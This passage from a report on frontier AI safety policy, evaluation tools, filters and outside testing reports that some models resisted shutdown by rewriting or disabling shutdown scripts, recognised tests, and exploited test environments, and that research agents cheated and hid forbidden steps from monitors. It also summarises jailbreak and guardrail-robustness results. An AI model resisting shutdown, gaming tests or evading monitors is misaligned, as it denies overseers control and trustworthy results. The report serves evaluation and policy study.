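Comparing companies that faced the deadlines with others that didn't can help a little. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller policies as the American and European deadlines approached. Of the other seven companies with policies, only Microsoft and Naver have new versions from 2026 in Zhu's collection. This difference looks like a strong effect of law.

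But four of the five had already revised their policies before 2026, when no law required them to. They also have some of the most capable models, which gives them more to revise. Meta is the only one of the five that went from no listed update to a major one, and it hasn't said that the law was the reason. The deadlines probably affected when companies published and what headings they used, but the evidence that the deadlines led to more testing is much weaker.

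Companies also influence lawmakers. CSIS found that the strictest American proposals failed, while milder ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Drafts of SB 53 and RAISE once required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both. The final text of SB 53 requires developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Compliance with a law written this way will be high from the first day, whether or not the law changes what developers do.

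Illinois may provide a better test, because its recently approved SB 315 requires outside evaluation. If companies that have avoided it start paying for it there, the law will be the obvious explanation. But companies sometimes accept outside testing without a mandate. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the strongest models they had in internal use, although SB 53 doesn't require such access.

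### Paperwork and small firms

Critics argue that these laws produce documents instead of safety. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 secures only "disclosure of intent", but that managing catastrophic risk would require proven abilities and verified compliance. The changes at Meta, Microsoft and xAI give this objection some support.

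Supporters can reply that a published policy now has legal consequences. Companies can be fined for breaking their own rules, and they must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Employees in California who report a breach have protection against retaliation. This protection may matter more than the fines, since staff can see whether a promised test took place and outsiders usually can't.

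California's fines are small compared with what a developer can gain by skipping safety tests. In the example of A and B, a developer gained $32 million by releasing an untested model. If the release broke the developer's own policy, one maximum fine in California would be $1 million. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. Even a one-in-nine chance of paying that would outweigh the gain. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may also rationally ignore rules on disclosing training data if obeying would expose them to more serious liability.

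The other common objection is that mandates burden small firms. It has little force against the laws passed so far, which exempt nearly all small firms, but it would apply if lawmakers extended the duties to the followers and deployers where adoption is weakest. Templates can reduce the work of complying. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a policy based on the EU Code and SB 53 that anyone can copy. But METR warns that it doesn't believe the draft reduces risks to acceptable levels, and a small developer could fill in the blanks in a few days and have a policy that looked complete without running any tests.

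Some requirements would make policies easier to check with little extra work. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. Software can mark the differences between two versions, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, though not of the one that dropped its pledge to pause. The EU's AI Office receives each signatory's updates within five business days, so it could compare versions without asking companies for more information.

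## Whether shared tools and outside testers lower the barriers

Laws and public grades give a company more reason to test its models, while shared tools and outside testers make the testing cheaper. Free software and outside specialists should draw in developers who did little testing before if the main obstacle is a lack of capacity. If it is weak incentives, most of the organisations that use them will be ones that would have tested anyway.

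### Evaluation software and ready-made tests

In May 2024 AISI made its evaluation software, Inspect, free to use. Inspect runs a model through a set of tasks, scores the answers and keeps a log that others can check. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers tests ready to run on any model. The collection had more than 90 tests in September 2025, according to its maintainers' page on the funding site Manifund, and more than 200 by June 2026, according to AISI.

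The collection often spares developers the tedious work of reviving code that the original researchers no longer maintain. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks, 27 of which had public code. The code and supporting material could have been much better, and newer benchmarks were not significantly better than older ones.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, replaced its own evaluation software with Inspect after a three-month trial. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the organization said it expected to gain features that would have taken months to build, such as secure sandboxes, which are sealed environments where an AI agent can run code without affecting anything outside. METR has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect, and other governments also use Inspect.

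AISI points out that evaluators who use Inspect also need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to audit their requests to model providers, and enough computing power to host models. Most teams build all this from scratch. AISI's *Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, describes its own arrangements and links to the code where possible, and a small team can adopt one part at a time. Even with the software and the playbook, a team still has to judge which threats matter for a particular model and whether a score is bad enough to stop a release.

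Apollo, METR and the government institutes were all testing models already. Individual researchers also use Inspect Evals, which is some evidence that free tools help people with few resources. But Inspect had been free for two years when four larger companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, got an F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index. Some of them may use it privately, but all four have engineers who could install it, so a lack of software can't have held them back.

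### Ready-made filters

A company that hosts a model can add a filter without retraining the model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, reports that developers often struggle to find a filter with the behaviour, speed and accuracy they need. Newer filters are meant to solve this by letting each developer write its own rules in ordinary language.

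Mistral, in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), describes a free filter of this kind. The developer supplies some context, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the text or image to judge. Shieldstral calculates a strength *y* for the answer "yes" and *n* for "no", and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

*score = eʸ ÷ (eʸ + eⁿ)*

If *y* is 2 higher than *n*, the score is 0.88. A developer can, for example, block everything that scores above 0.9 and send anything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a person for review. Shieldstral has three billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. In Mistral's own tests, it matched or beat filters up to seven times its size.

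Mistral evidently has people who understand safety well enough to build such a tool, so a lack of specialists probably doesn't explain why it has no safety policy.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also applies rules that the developer writes. OpenAI recommends it for subtle subjects and for developers who don't have enough examples to train their own filter. It is slower than a simple classifier, and TechInformed notes that large purpose-built classifiers can do better on some complex risks. The larger version scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test of applying several policies, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. That was slightly better than GPT-5, but low for a tool a company might rely on.

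A filter's advertised accuracy may not hold on new prompts either. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten free filters on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the new prompts that Young wrote. Its training data may have included the public prompts, but that probably explains only part of the drop, because the new prompts were also harder. Many of them disguised a harmful request as business or research. Two of the filters sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

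Even a fairly good filter creates work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small company handles 100,000 requests a month and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- Harmful requests flagged: *100 × 80% = 80*
- Harmless requests flagged: *99,900 × 2% = 1,998*

Fewer than 4% of the flagged requests are harmful. Checking every flagged request, at two minutes each, would take 69 hours a month, over 40% of one employee's time.

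### Templates and inherited results

A template policy gives a developer the headings and often some of the contents. The main documented example of use is DeepSeek's policy, which takes its red lines from the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applies that framework in a set of risk assessments, so a developer that borrows from it also has a worked example. ROOST, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up with $27 million, plans to share policy templates, moderation software and test data with smaller online platforms. But templates don't reduce the cost of testing or of holding back a product.

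Test results are more valuable to pass on. Cheng reports that under DeepSeek's policy, each model card will summarise the company's test results, including those from outside testers, partly to help deployers use the model safely. If the policy is still in force, these cards would address poor documentation, one of the two biggest complaints in Gao and colleagues' survey.

ChinaTechNews cautions that organisations covered by the EU's AI Act may still need to run their own tests before they use downloaded weights in high-risk work, so a summary won't replace testing for everyone. A developer could help more by publishing the tests along with the scores, in a form that runs in Inspect. Anyone who fine-tunes the model could then rerun the tests on the modified version and compare the scores.

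Outside testers can provide some of the safety information that a developer does not publish. Z.ai released no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but a company that builds on the model can read SaferAI's and CAISI's test results.

### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for an evaluation of the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Concordia AI published on 25 November 2026. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the consultancy designed, ran and interpreted the tests, the fee didn't depend on the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

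The evaluation covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models. It could help people find and exploit security flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human scores on some benchmarks and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work.

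In some tests, the model rewrote a script that would have shut it down. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without the filters that DeepSeek adds to its service, and in 12% with them. Concordia AI reports that the model rewrote the scripts, although ChinaTechNews described these as attempts. The consultancy also found that the model often recognised this kind of test as a test, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of what it would do in ordinary use.

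The safeguards were easy to weaken. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The terms were good, but the arrangement has weaknesses. DeepSeek chose Concordia AI as its tester, and Concordia AI had helped write the red lines in DeepSeek's policy. A consultancy that depends on developers for work has some reason to go easy on them, although these findings don't suggest that it did. Concordia AI also had only API access, so it couldn't test what someone could do by retraining the weights. It published its findings about three months after the release, too late to affect it.

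DeepSeek could have afforded its own testers, but it couldn't produce an independent result by itself, so this case is better evidence of a company's wish to be believed than of its lack of staff. Tencent used outside help at a more useful time. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, tested Tencent's Hy4 model before its release.

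### Testers who don't need an invitation

Fangcun AI also tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. It ran 34 evaluations through the public API and had results within two weeks of the model's release on 17 October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun AI warned that this model, too, often seemed to recognise the tests. The result is still useful to deployers, who can add a similar sentence to their standing instructions for free.

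Public institutes can test a hosted model without the developer's consent, but they can do much more once its weights are public, when anyone else can download it too. With a copy on their own machines, the institutes can remove the model's refusals, retrain it, and keep secret test questions off the developer's servers.

The assessment of Kimi K3 shows how tight the timing of outside testing can be. Moonshot released the hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, four days before that deadline, so Moonshot would have had very little time to reconsider if the results had been alarming. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they had to base the model's overall cyber score on one benchmark.

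Developers could make this work better by giving an institute full access a few weeks before they publish the weights. Later results can still warn deployers and help the developer with its next model. But the institutes have concentrated on the strongest models, so a very small developer can't count on their attention.

### Public red-teaming

Members of the public can serve as some of the testers that small companies lack. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots from late 2024, all organised by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence with a public body.

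The first pilot was an online exercise with the US standards agency, NIST. Any adult living in the United States could apply, and 457 people took part. They tried to make three language models give harmful advice about food, invent nonsensical travel plans or reveal the endings of films. The organisers chose the 30 best performers for a three-day event at a security conference in October, where two teams attacked office software from four companies that had applied to have their products tested. The third pilot, with Singapore's media and technology regulator, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

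Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such events can produce meaningful results and help small and medium-sized firms that couldn't otherwise meet their responsibilities. The Singapore exercise also produced data for new benchmarks. The pilots show that people will take part, but the paper doesn't report how many faults the testers found or how many the companies fixed, so it's unclear how much safer the products became. The pilots also dealt with film spoilers and travel plans, where the stakes are much lower than with biological weapons. The method seems best suited to deployers whose products serve people in many languages. It depends on companies being willing to submit their products, as the four at the conference were.

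### AI agents that do safety research

Finding a fault is of limited use to a developer that doesn't know how to fix it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of fixing ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, leaking private information, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

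For each fault, five agents worked side by side for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again. The agents could see one another's results. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the agent had closed:

*gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)*

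They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives 40%, but closing 80% of one and none of the other gives zero. So an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

Anthropic reports that the agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their leading methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best of these methods beat every proposal from 28 experienced researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because each researcher submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while an agent's result was the best of about 150 attempts.

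The cost is within reach of a small company. An agent used about $4 an hour in API fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost

*5 × 48 × $4 = $960*

per fault, plus the chips for training. An earlier study by Anthropic cost $22 per agent-hour with training included, which would make it about $5,300. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $36,000 for the same 240 hours. Anthropic has published the software so that other developers can use it on their own models.

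Much of the skilled work remains. People still have to choose the benchmarks, check that they measure the right thing and replace them when models outgrow them. Agents that trained against only one benchmark didn't find fixes that generalised. People also have to notice faults that no benchmark covers yet, and check that fixing one fault hasn't made another worse.

The agents need supervision too. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. A company with no safety researchers might not know what kinds of cheating to look for.

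All ten faults concern how a model behaves rather than what it can do. The agents could make a model less likely to deceive its users, but they couldn't replace an evaluation of whether it can help people make weapons.

### The risks of sharing tests

Sharing a test makes it less reliable, because its questions can end up in the next model's training data. A developer can guard against this by keeping some questions private, as Chen and colleagues did with one benchmark for each fault. But a small developer can benefit from a private test only if someone who holds the questions agrees to run it. Public institutes therefore have a good reason to offer testing as a service as well as publish software.

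Some tests are also dangerous to publish. Correct answers to a test on problems in growing viruses could help the people the test was meant to guard against. ExploitBench is public and uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Publishing flaws that have fixes is probably acceptable, but a similar set of unpatched flaws would help criminals. Safety software can be misused as well, since someone could presumably set Anthropic's agents to lower a safety score instead of raising it.

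The most likely mistake is to treat a pass as proof of safety. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro sometimes looked up answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, which can make a score misleading. A small company whose product passes a single run of a downloaded test may become more confident with little reason. It should state what it tested and how thoroughly, and keep monitoring the product after release.

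### What a ten-person developer would save

The table ranks the options by how much they would probably save a company with ten employees that trains its own general-purpose model and sells access to it. The values are rough estimates based on the salaries and prices given earlier, and the figure for filters assumes that three engineers would take three months to build one.

| Rank | Option | Value of the work it replaces | What the company still has to do |
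|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation software and ready-made tests | $0.4 million to $2.9 million for one serious biology benchmark | Choose the tests and interpret the scores |
| 2 | Ready-made filters | $110,000 to $140,000 | Test the filter and review what it flags |
| 3 | AI agents that fix faults | $31,000 to $35,000 per fault | Choose the benchmarks and check for cheating |
| 4 | Outside experts | $125,000 or more, but only if someone else pays | Find a willing tester and fix the faults |
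| 5 | Template policy | $3,000 to $28,000 | Run the tests the policy promises |
| 6 | Public red-teaming | Hard to value without results | Wait for a suitable event and apply |
| 7 | Inherited test results | Nothing, because the model is new | Run all its own tests |

Outside experts rank below AI agents because a company this small is unlikely to get their help for free. If it had a one-in-ten chance of a free month of expert red-teaming worth $125,000, the expected saving would be $12,500. It might still pay for outside testing, but the main benefit would be avoiding the trouble of recruiting rather than saving money.

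The order changes if the company, like the medical firm described earlier, fine-tunes an open-weight model instead of training its own. Inherited results then come first, provided the original developer tested copies of the model trained for misuse.

None of these options gives the company someone who can decide what a bad result means and postpone a launch. In a company of ten, that person will often be the founder, who also has the most to lose from a delay.

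A randomised trial could show whether cheaper testing raises adoption. A funder could find 200 small developers about to release a model and offer half of them a working copy of Inspect, a filter and two weeks of a specialist's time. If 10% of the developers not offered help tested their models for dangerous abilities before release, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% among those offered it. A clear rise would be strong evidence for the capacity view. If most of the developers turned the help down, it would be hard to argue that cost explains low adoption.
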